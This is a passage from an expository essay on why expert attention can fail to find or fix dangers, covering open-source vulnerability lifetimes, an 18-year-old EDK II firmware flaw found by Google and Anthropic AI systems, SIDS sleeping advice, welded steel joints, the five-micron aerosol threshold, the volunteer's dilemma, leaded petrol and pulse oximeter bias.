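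In these cases, competent people had looked and found the problem. The process failed at the third step, because such discoveries are valuable to whoever keeps them secret. Some experts knew about the flaws in detail for years before the public heard of them.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in widely used software, including web browsers and Android, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent are discovered independently at least twice within a year, a higher rate than RAND's. The difference probably comes partly from the data. Popular browsers attract many bug hunters, some working for rewards, whereas a group that stockpiles flaws has good reason to prefer obscure ones. RAND's figure also omits cases where rival groups found the same flaw and kept it secret.

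Even on the higher estimate, at least four in five discoveries had no second finder within the year. This counts against the many-eyes theory. If plenty of skilled people were examining the same code thoroughly, they would often find the same flaws. Low overlap usually means that many flaws remain undiscovered, and statisticians can use it to estimate how many.

A later study of far more projects, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2022), estimated how long vulnerabilities in large open-source projects remained before they were fixed. The average was about four years, but it varied by project, from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

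The researchers also found that the lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so a surviving flaw has about the same chance of being caught each year, however old it is. With an average lifetime of four years, that chance is about 22 percent. About 29 percent of the original flaws would remain after five years, and about 1 percent after 18 years. The true survival rates must be somewhat higher, because the researchers could only measure flaws that somebody eventually found.

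### Do flaws run out?

If developers steadily remove flaws and add no new ones, old code should gradually become safer. Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested this in *Milk or Wine* by studying OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for taking security seriously, across seven and a half years and 15 releases.

The study focused on code that already existed when the study period began. This code made up 61 percent of the lines in the latest version and accounted for 62 percent of the vulnerabilities reported over the period. The rate at which people reported vulnerabilities in it fell slowly, and the statistical evidence for the decline was strong. Half of these flaws survived for at least 2.6 years after the study period began, and they had been in the code for some time before that.

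A fall in reports could also mean that people had lost interest in searching. This seems less likely for OpenBSD than for most software, since the project is known largely for auditing its code. Vander Stoep and Rebert (2024), writing for Google's security team in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*, drew a similar conclusion from vulnerability lifetimes. They calculated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

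This is the best evidence in software for a modest version of the argument from expert attention. People who keep working on the same code do remove its flaws, and someone choosing between old and new code with no other information should trust the old code more.

Experts don't necessarily remove every flaw. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, according to Compare the Cloud's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview Found Critical Flaws in Every Major Browser*. A bug that old entered the code around 1999, so it was there for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Their data could show a decline in reported flaws but could not include flaws that everyone had missed.

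Finding one old bug is consistent with the decline. If developers remove 99 percent of a project's several hundred flaws, a few remain, and an attacker may need only one. For a safety claim, the number of flaws left and the harm each could do matter more than the percentage removed.

### An 18-year-old flaw in server firmware

In 2026 two AI developers found a flaw in code that several groups of experts had already examined. The code's history is unusually well documented. EDK II is an open-source project that most hardware makers use to build firmware, the software that runs first when a computer is switched on. One of its packages lets a computer load its operating system over a network, which companies do when they set up servers in bulk.

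The mistake dates from April 2008, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). In November 2010, new code brought it into the part of the package that handles IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. It could let an attacker run software on a server before the operating system loaded. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, eventually rated its severity at 9.5 out of 10. But an attacker had to reach the machine during the seconds or minutes while it was starting up over the network.

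Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, summarises Anthropic's account of this code's history. Maintainers revised it four times, security auditors reviewed it, and other projects fuzzed it, feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it would break. None of them noticed the flaw. It isn't clear how long the auditors spent on the faulty lines, and an audit of a large project may spend only minutes on any one function.

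In January 2024 the French security firm Quarkslab disclosed nine other vulnerabilities in the same package. SecurityWeek quotes the firm's researchers as saying they had made only a "cursory inspection". If a quick look turned up nine serious flaws, earlier reviewers must have missed a great deal, and the quick look is unlikely to have found everything either.

The Hacker News reports that the package has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. In February 2026, TianoCore ranked it as its highest-priority unmaintained package. Hardware makers kept building it into their products, and any of them could have assumed that TianoCore was maintaining the code, much as the county assumed that the state was inspecting the bridge.

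Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026, using a review system built on its Gemini models. Before an engineer sees the results, the system compares candidate findings, discards duplicates and checks whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. The team then used the flaw in a laboratory to start a machine with unapproved software while Secure Boot, the check meant to prevent this, was still on.

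An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September, working from the code alone. Faisal reports that the model considered how the code would handle an abnormal input of a kind human reviewers tend to overlook. If that is right, the auditors may have shared a blind spot. The model also wrote a fix and tests for it, which Anthropic's researchers checked before sending the fix to the maintainers.

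TianoCore merged the fix into EDK II on 15 October and published a warning a week later. Between May and October, at least one team of experts knew about a critical flaw that the public did not. Such a delay is reasonable because announcing a flaw before a fix exists would help attackers. But it also means that a lack of reported flaws in the last few months is only weak evidence that any software is safe, even when people are searching it well and intend to report what they find.

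The merged fix didn't protect any servers by itself. Each hardware maker has to build the corrected code into its own firmware, test it and release it, and server owners then have to install the update and restart machines they would prefer to keep running. The manufacturer HPE lists corrected versions dated 11 to 13 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), published on 30 November, says the fix could take months to reach machines already in use. A server could therefore easily still have had the flaw in October, even though experts had already fixed the code.

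Eighteen years should not be taken as typical. If EDK II resembled the average project in the lifetime study, only about one in 90 of its flaws would last that long, and flaws that old are the ones that make headlines. But EDK II is probably worse than average, because the studied projects were large and active and this package had no maintainer.

Other old flaws were found the same year, some in much more heavily used code. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that in October 2026 researchers working partly with an OpenAI model found two critical, decades-old vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used on nearly 70 percent of websites. Officials in several countries told companies to install the fix or consider taking their sites down, and some of Wikipedia's services went offline for a time. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable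 Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw dating from 2003 in Linux, which was Raymond's own example of software with enough eyeballs.

### What cheap AI search changes

These discoveries show that experts who had been able to read a piece of code for 20 years were less likely to have found its serious flaws than many people believed before 2026. The lack of serious reports is therefore weaker evidence of safety for all old code that experts have been able to read, including code that no AI system has searched yet.

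The size of the change depends on how confident someone was initially. With the same 20 percent prior as for the imaginary bridges, users who cut their estimate of the detection probability from 90 percent to 50 percent should raise their estimate of the chance of a remaining flaw from about 2 percent to 11 percent, even though the program is no more dangerous than before.

An AI search that finds nothing can restore much of that confidence. If the search has an 80 percent chance of finding a serious flaw that people have missed, and it finds none, the probability of such a flaw falls from 11 percent to about 2 percent again. The second estimate has a better basis than the first because somebody definitely performed the search and can repeat it or test how well it works, while decades of general attention are much harder to audit.

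The 80 percent figure is the weakest assumption because an AI system can overlook the same flaws as earlier reviewers, especially if it learned what a flaw looks like from the ones people had already found. If the search has a 30 percent chance of catching a flaw that human reviewers missed, finding nothing lowers the probability that a flaw remains only slightly, from 11 percent to 8 percent.

Researchers can measure how much an AI search misses the way Godlee's team measured reviewers, by giving it code with a known flaw. The security researcher Sean Heelan did this in May 2025 with OpenAI's o3 model and a vulnerability he had found in Linux by hand. When he gave the model the relevant section of code, it found the flaw in 8 of 100 attempts and reported no bug in 66. When he gave it a larger section, it found the flaw in 1 of 100 attempts.

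Models have improved greatly since then, so those percentages are a poor guide to a search in late 2026, but they do show why the details of a search matter. If each attempt independently has an 8 percent chance of finding a flaw, 20 attempts have about an 81 percent chance of finding it. At 1 percent per attempt, the chance is about 18 percent. In either case, if all 20 attempts found nothing, the developer could truthfully say that an advanced AI model had searched the code 20 times without finding a flaw. More attempts won't help if the model can't recognise the flaw.

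Google and Anthropic found the same flaw about four months apart. This may mean that AI systems have become so thorough that two of them searching the same code will usually find the same things, in which case an empty result deserves a lot of trust. Or the two systems may have similar strengths, and so are likely to have similar weaknesses. One shared discovery isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers would need to know how many flaws each company's system found in the same code and how many of those the other one missed.

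Anthropic concluded from the overlap, according to Faisal, that if two companies could find the flaw independently, so could other people with similar tools. The survival times that RAND measured came from a period when searching took scarce human skill. As searching becomes easier, attackers are likely to find old flaws sooner too. Twenty years without an attack shouldn't reassure an owner who hasn't searched, because attackers mostly lacked these tools during that time.

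Searches that take little effort also produce more reports than people can easily handle. Sabin notes that security researchers had been sceptical of AI-generated reports because many turned out to be minor bugs or false alarms. A volunteer who has read 40 worthless reports may not read the next one carefully, so a real flaw could get stuck at the third step, like the bridge inspector's warning after her two scratches. Google's system filters its findings before an engineer sees them, and Anthropic sent a tested repair along with its discovery. Both practices make a report more likely to lead to a fix.

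Whether to trust a program now depends a good deal on whether anyone has run a capable search for flaws on the version in use. Without such a search, a long history with no reported flaws is weaker evidence of safety than it would have been a few years ago. Even a search that finds nothing covers only the code as it was that day, and any later change may introduce a new flaw.

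## How have whole fields overlooked a danger for decades?

The firmware flaw lasted 18 years partly because hardly anyone was maintaining the code. Other dangers have lasted even longer in fields full of careful professionals who published their results and wanted to keep people safe. Sometimes experts kept recommending a dangerous practice after evidence of the danger had been published.

### Babies who slept on their fronts

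From the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, many books on baby care told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended back sleeping in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care* but front sleeping in the 1956 edition. He argued that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit, and might flatten its head by always turning to the same side. Other authors repeated these arguments. Nobody had tested the one about choking, though it sounds reasonable. Front sleeping turned out to be a major cause of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), in which a baby dies without warning and investigators can't explain why.

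*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) compared the advice in 83 books and pamphlets with the evidence available at the time. An early warning came in 1944, when Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noticed that about two-thirds of babies who seemed to have suffocated had been lying face down, although babies didn't usually sleep that way then. Health officials began advising parents not to put babies to sleep face down.

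A year later a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets, and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only when he used a rubber sheet. He also complained that the suffocation theory made parents blame themselves. The campaign soon ended. Most doctors seem to have rejected Abramson's observation that babies died face down along with the suffocation theory, although Woolley had evidence only against the theory.

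To establish a risk, a researcher also has to know how living babies sleep. The first study to compare babies who died with living babies began in London in 1958 and was published in 1965. In that study, 25 percent of the babies who died were on their fronts, compared with 11 percent of the living babies. A second study, from Northern Ireland, was published in 1970.

Gilbert and colleagues used cumulative meta-analysis to work out when the risk could have been known. A meta-analysis combines several studies into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In the cumulative version, the researcher adds the studies in order of publication and recalculates the estimate after each one. This shows the earliest date at which chance had become an unlikely explanation for the results.

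The estimate in this case is an odds ratio. Researchers divide the number of babies who slept on their fronts by the number who slept on their backs, first among the babies who died and then among living babies, and divide the first result by the second. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and because SIDS is rare, an odds ratio of 3 means roughly three times the risk.

Suppose two studies each find an odds ratio of 3, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.8 to 12. Both intervals include 1, so each team could fairly report finding no clear effect. If the studies are independent, combining them gives a narrower interval, from 1.1 to 7.9, which excludes 1. The real combined result after the 1970 study was similar, with an odds ratio for front against back of 2.93 and an interval from 1.15 to 7.47.

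Nobody did this calculation at the time. The researchers treated sleeping position as one of many factors associated with SIDS, and didn't systematically review earlier results. No further study of the effect of sleeping position appeared until 1986, although several teams had collected the data. One British team gathered its figures between 1976 and 1979 but didn't publish them until 1988. An American researcher, Bergman, found that 85 percent of the SIDS babies in a large study had been on their fronts. He said the proportion was similar among babies in the community, but gave no figures for living babies. Some researchers also combined back and side sleeping, which made the danger of front sleeping harder to see. With the two combined, the running total didn't become statistically significant until 1986.

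Another reason for concern was that SIDS rates stayed roughly level while other causes of infant death declined, according to *Sleeping Position* (2026), a research summary by the British charity Lullaby Trust. In Britain, experts thought recorded cases had risen because doctors were attributing deaths to SIDS that they would once have put down to respiratory disease.

The bad advice also made its own effects harder to detect. Families who follow health advice tend to have babies already at lower risk of SIDS. While experts recommended front sleeping, these families adopted it, so it looked less dangerous than it was. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. The combined odds ratio for front sleeping was 2.95 in studies before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones, though bereaved parents may also have become less willing to report a position they now knew to be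 dangerous.

After more studies appeared in the late 1980s, several countries launched campaigns against front sleeping, and SIDS fell by 50 to 70 percent in many of them. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that the earlier advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts had caused 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. For England and Wales, they assumed that the death rate without that advice would have been the same as in the year after the British campaign. This method is crude because it credits the new advice with the whole improvement, but even half as many deaths would be a terrible toll, given that changing a baby's sleeping position was free.

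Detection, the second of the five steps, failed for most of this period. Researchers had studied how babies slept, but the risk was clear only to someone who combined their results, and Gilbert and colleagues found no overview of the studies before 1988.

### A trusted joint in steel buildings

In a welded steel moment frame, a building's beams are welded rigidly to its columns, and the frame resists an earthquake by bending. Engineers expected the steel near the joints to bend permanently without breaking, which would absorb much of the earthquake's energy. Building codes relied on this and let designers make the frames much weaker than they would need to be to survive a strong earthquake without bending permanently. The calculation behind that lower strength would no longer hold if the joints snapped instead.

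In *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames*, Hamburger and Malley (2019) recall that by 1988 most engineers regarded these frames as the "gold standard" for earthquake resistance. The building code used in the western United States prescribed a particular joint. Engineers who preferred another had to prove that it would work and design it for forces 25 percent higher.

Engineers' confidence in modern welded steel frames rested partly on earthquakes that had tested very different buildings. *Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings in Earthquakes* (Reis and Bonowitz, 2000) points out that the steel frames admired after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 had riveted joints and masonry walls. Later reports used "steel frame" for almost any building with steel in it. Before 1989, strong earthquakes had shaken only a handful of modern welded frames, and inspectors rarely examined the joints,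 which were hidden behind ceilings and fireproofing.

The rest of the confidence came from laboratory tests. Over thirty years, researchers bent more than a hundred joints back and forth to see how far they would go, and in nearly every series some broke too early. In 1985 a team tested eight half-size joints for a planned 47-storey tower in San Francisco. The team considered it essential for a joint to rotate permanently by at least 2 percent of a radian, or just over one degree, with a margin for safety. Only three exceeded 2 percent and six of the eight failed in a brittle way, but the researchers concluded that they had verified the design.

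Those joints had beams 18 inches deep, and the tower was to have beams 36 inches deep. No team before 1994 tested a beam deeper than 24 inches or heavier than 76 pounds per foot. Many of the joints that later fractured in real buildings held beams 30 or 36 inches deep, weighing up to 300 pounds per foot. A deeper beam puts more strain on the weld when it bends. Early frames had many small beams, and nearly every joint shared the load. As labour became more expensive, designers saved money by relying on a few large joints, so the tests matched the buildings of 1970 better than those of 1990.

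Welding on site was also worse than researchers assumed. A welder often sat on top of the beam and had to stop and restart the lower weld halfway across, because the middle of the beam was in the way. The welder also left a steel bar in place, which hid the bottom of the weld from inspectors. When a laboratory joint broke early because of a poor weld, researchers usually put it down to bad workmanship on that specimen. But if poor welds are common in real buildings, the early break is one of the most useful results of the test.

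Even a perfect result would have shown little about reliability. If all eight joints in a test pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31 percent, because at that rate all eight would pass about one time in twenty. A large building may have hundreds of such joints.

In December 1993, a month before the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles, the researchers Engelhardt and Husain published tests of eight joints that they had welded much as crews did on site. All eight fractured at or near a weld, and only one reached a rotation of 1.5 percent. The researchers suspected that such bad welds were typical, but a prominent welding expert had already dismissed the idea as "very much out of line".

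Hamburger and Malley describe how a broken bolt fell on an engineer's head when he opened a ceiling while inspecting Santa Clarita's city hall. Removing the fireproofing revealed cracked joints. Engineers eventually confirmed damage in about a hundred buildings. None of these buildings' steel frames collapsed and the broken joints killed nobody, but repairs typically cost $5,000 to $8,000 per joint, and at least one building was not worth repairing. *Evaluation of pre-northridge steel moment-resisting frame joints* describes later tests of twelve full-scale joints of the old type, all of which fractured early.

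After Northridge, some owners in the San Francisco area had their buildings checked for damage from the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. In one building, people had noticed only cracked finishes and slightly shifted windows, and for seven years it had counted as another success for welded steel. In 1996, engineers opened up about sixteen of its joints and found obvious damage in twelve. They eventually found 107 damaged joints.

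SAC Joint Venture's *SAC Phase 1 Analytical Studies of Building Performance* summarises interviews with engineers and others who dealt with the damage. None of the engineers had expected the joints to break without bending first. A few had privately doubted that the welds would hold, but felt they had no basis for rejecting the building code's assumptions. They also admitted that engineers had tended to forget poor test results before the earthquake. Testing staff reported finding "OK" chalk marks from an earlier inspection on columns whose fireproofing nobody had removed.

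The process failed at the first step in the buildings because inspectors didn't look at the joints. It failed at the third step in the laboratories, where researchers saw fractures and reported them for more than twenty years, but neither they nor their readers took them seriously enough. Egor Popov, the leading Californian researcher on these joints, later said, "My flaw was that I wasn't sufficiently loudmouthed about how bad they were."

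### The five-micron line

Before 2020, guidance on respiratory diseases generally distinguished two ways they spread through the air. Droplets larger than five microns, or five thousandths of a millimetre, supposedly fell to the ground within a metre or two of the person who coughed them out. Smaller particles, called aerosols, could float across a room. Distance and clean hands should protect people against a disease that spreads only by droplets, but people also need ventilation and better masks if it spreads by aerosols.

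Five microns is far too small for the dividing line. A particle of that size takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres in still air, and the air in a room is never still. William and Mildred Wells studied the question in the 1930s, and William calculated that droplets larger than about 100 microns land before they dry out, while smaller ones dry out first and leave a residue that floats. In still air, a small droplet's falling speed increases with roughly the square of its diameter, so a 100-micron droplet falls about 400 times as fast as a five-micron one.

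*How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) traced the five-micron threshold back through the citations in guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Often the guidance gave no source for the number. When it did, the citations frequently led back to Wells, whose 1934 papers don't mention a five-micron threshold.

The five-micron cutoff probably came from research on industrial dust in the 1930s and 1940s, which suggested that only particles of one to five microns reach the deepest parts of the lungs. That was important for tuberculosis, which was for years the main example of an airborne disease. By 1964 Alexander Langmuir, the chief epidemiologist at what became the CDC, was using five microns to separate large droplets from aerosols. People had begun using a limit on how deep particles travel into the lungs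 to judge how long they stay in the air. Randall and colleagues found no document in which anyone explicitly made this change, so their account is partly inference.

The mistake fitted what health officials already believed. In 1910 Charles Chapin, an influential American health officer, argued that diseases spread by close contact and hardly ever through the air. He was fighting a lingering older theory that bad air caused disease. For the next five decades, experts treated airborne spread as negligible or minor for every major respiratory disease, according to *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, a 2022 analysis. This view lasted until 1962, when researchers demonstrated that tuberculosis spreads through the air.

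People mostly infect those near them, and officials also took this as proof that droplets were responsible. But aerosols are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so both theories predict close-range infection. Later readers also remembered the German bacteriologist Carl Flügge's work from the 1890s as showing that droplets fall within a metre or two, though his team had found bacteria up to nine metres from people who sneezed.

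In March 2020 the WHO posted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne" on social media and called the opposite view misinformation. In the first months of the pandemic, official advice was that health workers needed N95 respirators, which filter out fine particles, only during procedures such as putting a tube down a patient's throat. In July, 239 scientists wrote to health agencies urging them to recognise airborne spread. The CDC didn't use the words "airborne" or "aerosol" to describe how the virus spreads until October. Randall and colleagues note that the WHO's committee on infection control included several experts on handwashing and none on airborne transmission. Wang's 2021 review, *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses*, suggests that aerosols may be the main way the virus spreads.

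It is hard to say how many infections better guidance would have prevented. Randall and colleagues offer no estimate, and governments might have been slow to recommend masks and ventilation for other reasons. The delay is easier to measure, since Wells's much larger figure had been in print for 86 years when the pandemic began.

The main failure was at the first step, because hardly anyone looked. Each author who copied the number could assume that an earlier author had checked it. A hundred guidelines that copy the same number are no better evidence for it than the first. Reading the papers that the guidelines cited would have been enough to find the mistake.

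### Selection and hindsight

These cases are included because they were failures, and historians rarely investigate why standard advice turned out to be fine. They therefore can't show how often experts overlook a danger for decades. To estimate that, a researcher would have to choose expert beliefs without knowing how they had turned out, for example by checking every safety recommendation in Spock's 1956 edition against what doctors know now. Perhaps nearly all of them would hold up. A fair sample would also include dangers that experts found and removed, and would count separately those they knew about and tolerated.

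These cases can show that a field may overlook a danger for decades, and how that happens. One clear case is enough to show that detection isn't guaranteed, even though people often argue that with so many experts working for so long, somebody would have noticed. Detection may still be likely, but the size and age of a field are poor reasons to assume that its probability is near 100 percent. Any list of historical oversights also undercounts them, because it can include only the ones that somebody eventually discovered.

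The other objection is that the dangers look obvious only because we know how things turned out. This objection is weakest for the five-micron line, since anyone could have compared the number with its supposed source at any time. Still, correcting the number wouldn't by itself have shown how a new virus spreads, and in March 2020 the WHO could reasonably have said that it didn't know.

Hindsight matters more with the steel joints. Reis and Bonowitz say that the pattern of fractures may not have been apparent from any single study, and in 1965 experts had evidence that a joint could tolerate considerable weld defects without losing strength. After the earthquake, many engineers made the opposite mistake. They counted old flaws in the welds as new damage in early reports, and one newsletter carried a claim of two hundred damaged buildings. Nearly half of the buildings that engineers inspected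 had no damaged joints. But the 1985 team could see at the time that six of its eight joints had failed in a brittle way.

The objection is strongest for sleeping position. By 1970 there were only two studies, and the lower end of their combined interval was 1.15, barely above no effect. The London team didn't publish its split between front, side and back until 1972, and then only as a chart, so Gilbert and colleagues had to get the exact figures from one of its members. The London study also compared the position dead babies were found in with the position living babies usually slept in. Froggatt, who ran the Northern Irish study, doubted his own result because it disappeared when he used the position the babies were found in. Researchers were also considering many possible causes of SIDS, and if they had tested 40 harmless factors, about two would have looked statistically significant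 by chance.

A careful doctor in 1970 therefore couldn't have been sure that front sleeping killed babies. But she could have noticed that nobody had good evidence for recommending it and asked for a third study, which didn't appear for another 16 years.

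## Why do known dangers go unrepaired?

Even when everyone accepts that a danger is real, the repair can wait because it is nobody's job in particular. The same was true of a third study of how babies slept, which many researchers could have done. The county supervisor who left the bridge crack for next year's budget believed the inspector and had all the information he needed. The argument from expert attention works only if experts fix the problems they find, which depends a great deal on who pays for the repair and who benefits from it.

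### When anyone could act

Suppose N engineers at a firm all know about a crack, and any of them could get it repaired by spending an unpleasant week arguing with management. Spending the week lowers that engineer's payoff by c. A repair raises every engineer's payoff by v, which is more than c, and a second volunteer adds nothing. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. An engineer who is the only one to know about the crack will act, but one whose colleagues also know would prefer that one of them spend the week.

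Suppose they can't agree on who should do it, and they all reason alike. Let q be the probability that any one of them does nothing. An engineer who acts gets v − c for certain. An engineer who waits gets v if at least one of the other N − 1 acts, which has probability 1 − q^(N−1). The two choices must be worth the same, because otherwise everyone would pick the better one and it would stop being better:

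v − c = v(1 − q^(N−1))

This gives q^(N−1) = c/v, so q = (c/v)^(1/(N−1)). The crack remains if all N engineers do nothing, which has probability q^N, or

(c/v)^(N/(N−1))

If the week costs a fifth of what each engineer gains, the results are:

| Engineers who know | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
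| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Adding reviewers makes it more likely that someone finds a flaw, unless they all share a blind spot. But in this model, the more people know about the flaw, the less likely it is that anyone repairs it.

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches c/v, the burden of complaining divided by the benefit. If the firm made complaining so easy that this ratio was 1/100, that chance would stay below 1 percent in a group of any size. The firm could also make one engineer responsible for reporting the crack. She would then act while the others waited, and the crack would be repaired every time. The neglected firmware package in EDK II had lacked such a person since mid-2023.

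The formula probably overstates the risk that nobody in a large group will volunteer. When the economists Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith ran the game in a laboratory in 2017, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were less likely to have no volunteers. Real people behave less consistently than the people in the model, so a larger group is more likely to include at least one person who volunteers out of unusual generosity or confusion.

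### The smoke-filled room

The engineers in the model know that the crack is dangerous. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested what people do when they are less sure. They let smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. According to figures quoted by the AI researcher Katja Grace (2021), 75 percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke. When three students sat together, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Only 10 percent of students reported it when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

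If three students had each acted as they would have alone, all three would have stayed silent less than 2 percent of the time. The volunteer's dilemma explains only part of the gap between that figure and the experiment's result. With three people and the same costs as before, it predicts that nobody acts about 9 percent of the time, but the groups in the experiment stayed silent far more often. Eight groups is a small sample, but the result with the actors supports the same conclusion.

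The students who stayed in the room mostly said they hadn't thought it was smoke from a fire. Each of them had seen two other people sitting calmly, which is usually evidence that nothing is wrong. But the others were calm partly because they were also watching the people around them. Some of the engineers who privately doubted the welds in steel buildings were in a similar position, because they saw everyone else following the building code.

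Yudkowsky applies the experiment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything the human mind can. He thinks the main use of a fire alarm is to make it socially acceptable to leave. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He thinks no signal will do this for AGI, so people who wait for one will wait until it is too late.

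Grace doubts that fire alarms work like this even for fires. In a filmed repeat of the experiment, a fire alarm rang as well, and the people surrounded by actors still stayed in their seats. She also describes a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where customers had been reluctant to leave their meals. In her view, people usually act on a danger gradually, as evidence builds up, more people discuss it, and a few speak early despite the embarrassment. She thinks fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it.

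Her evidence that people ignore alarms comes partly from tweets, and people who leave a building normally have little reason to tweet about it. The more general point seems right, because societies have dealt with many dangers without a single unmistakable alarm. But it leaves open how long the gradual process takes. It took about half a century for lead in petrol, largely because the companies that sold the lead also paid for most of the research on it.

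### Leaded petrol and the people who studied it

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and the manufacturer suspended sales the following year. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General then spent several months examining drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer use might cause harm that a short study couldn't detect. It asked the government to keep investigating with public money.

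Industry paid for most of the later research instead. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati doctor, was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. He also ran a university laboratory that Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont had helped to fund. For about forty years he was the leading American authority on lead in the human body.

Kehoe argued that people had always absorbed some lead from nature and got rid of it safely, and that poisoning began only above about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. The CDC now recommends follow-up for children at 3.5. His main evidence included a study of farmers in a remote part of Mexico, who had lead in their bodies despite living far from traffic. Kehoe had meant to measure people without industrial exposure, but the farmers ate from lead-glazed dishes, which exposed them to lead from another source.

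Robert Kehoe, the medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, said the industry would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone could show that it harmed the public. In a 1998 history of the dispute, the environmental chemist Jerome Nriagu calls this the "show me the data" approach. The offer would have been fair if independent scientists had been collecting the data, but few of them had the money to do so. The lack of proof therefore mainly reflected a lack of independent research.

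The best-known challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist with no medical training. He had worked out the age of the Earth by measuring lead in meteorites, and had struggled for years to keep lead from the surroundings out of his samples. In 1965 he published a paper estimating that the average American carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had compared people with others who lived in the industrial age, while Patterson used rocks and seawater to estimate how much lead people had carried before it.

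The journal asked Kehoe to review the paper. He thought Patterson was badly ignorant of biology but recommended publishing it anyway, so that others could answer it. Patterson soon lost research money from the petroleum industry and the US Public Health Service. In 1971 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, left him off its panel on lead in the air, although few people knew more about the subject.

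Lead came out of petrol faster once a powerful company had a use for the change. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in the mid-1970s to meet new limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins converters. General Motors therefore needed unleaded petrol, and it no longer earned anything from leaded petrol because it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. Regulators cut the permitted amount of lead in stages and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Average lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre. Part of the decline came from other changes, such as food cans without lead solder. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

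Research paid for by an industry can still be useful. Kehoe's measurements helped make the factories that produced the additive much safer, which the companies wanted because they employed the workers. He was least reliable on whether the public was absorbing a harmful amount of lead, where his sponsors had the most to lose. Anyone who relies on the experts in a field should therefore find out who pays them, including when AI companies fund research on their own models.

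### Readings that are wrong for somebody else

The people who would have to pay for a repair often gain almost nothing from it, because the danger threatens somebody else. This differs from the volunteer's dilemma, in which the person who makes the repair shares in the benefit.

A pulse oximeter clips onto a patient's finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying from how much of each light is absorbed. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and readings tend to be too high on dark skin, so a patient can be dangerously short of oxygen while the screen shows a normal reading.

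Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin reported the problem in 1990. They compared oximeter readings with direct measurements of arterial blood in patients on ventilators. A reading of 92 percent reliably meant that a white patient had enough oxygen, but for Black patients doctors needed a reading of 95 percent. Large errors were also more common in Black patients, at 27 percent against 11 percent in white patients.

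Thirty years later, Michael Sjoding and colleagues looked for the same problem in hospital records. They took oximeter readings of 92 to 96 percent and counted how often the patient's true oxygen level was below 88 percent. At the University of Michigan's hospital in 2020, this happened in 11.7 percent of these readings from Black patients and 3.6 percent of those from white patients. In older records from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 percent.

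The official test made the fault easy to miss. In 2013 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked manufacturers to test an oximeter on at least ten healthy volunteers, of whom at least two, or 15 percent, should have dark skin. For a finger clip, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) over all the readings had to be no more than about three percentage points. A device that is exactly right on eight volunteers and reads six points too high on the two with dark skin would pass, because its typical error is √(0.2 × 36), or about 2.7 points.

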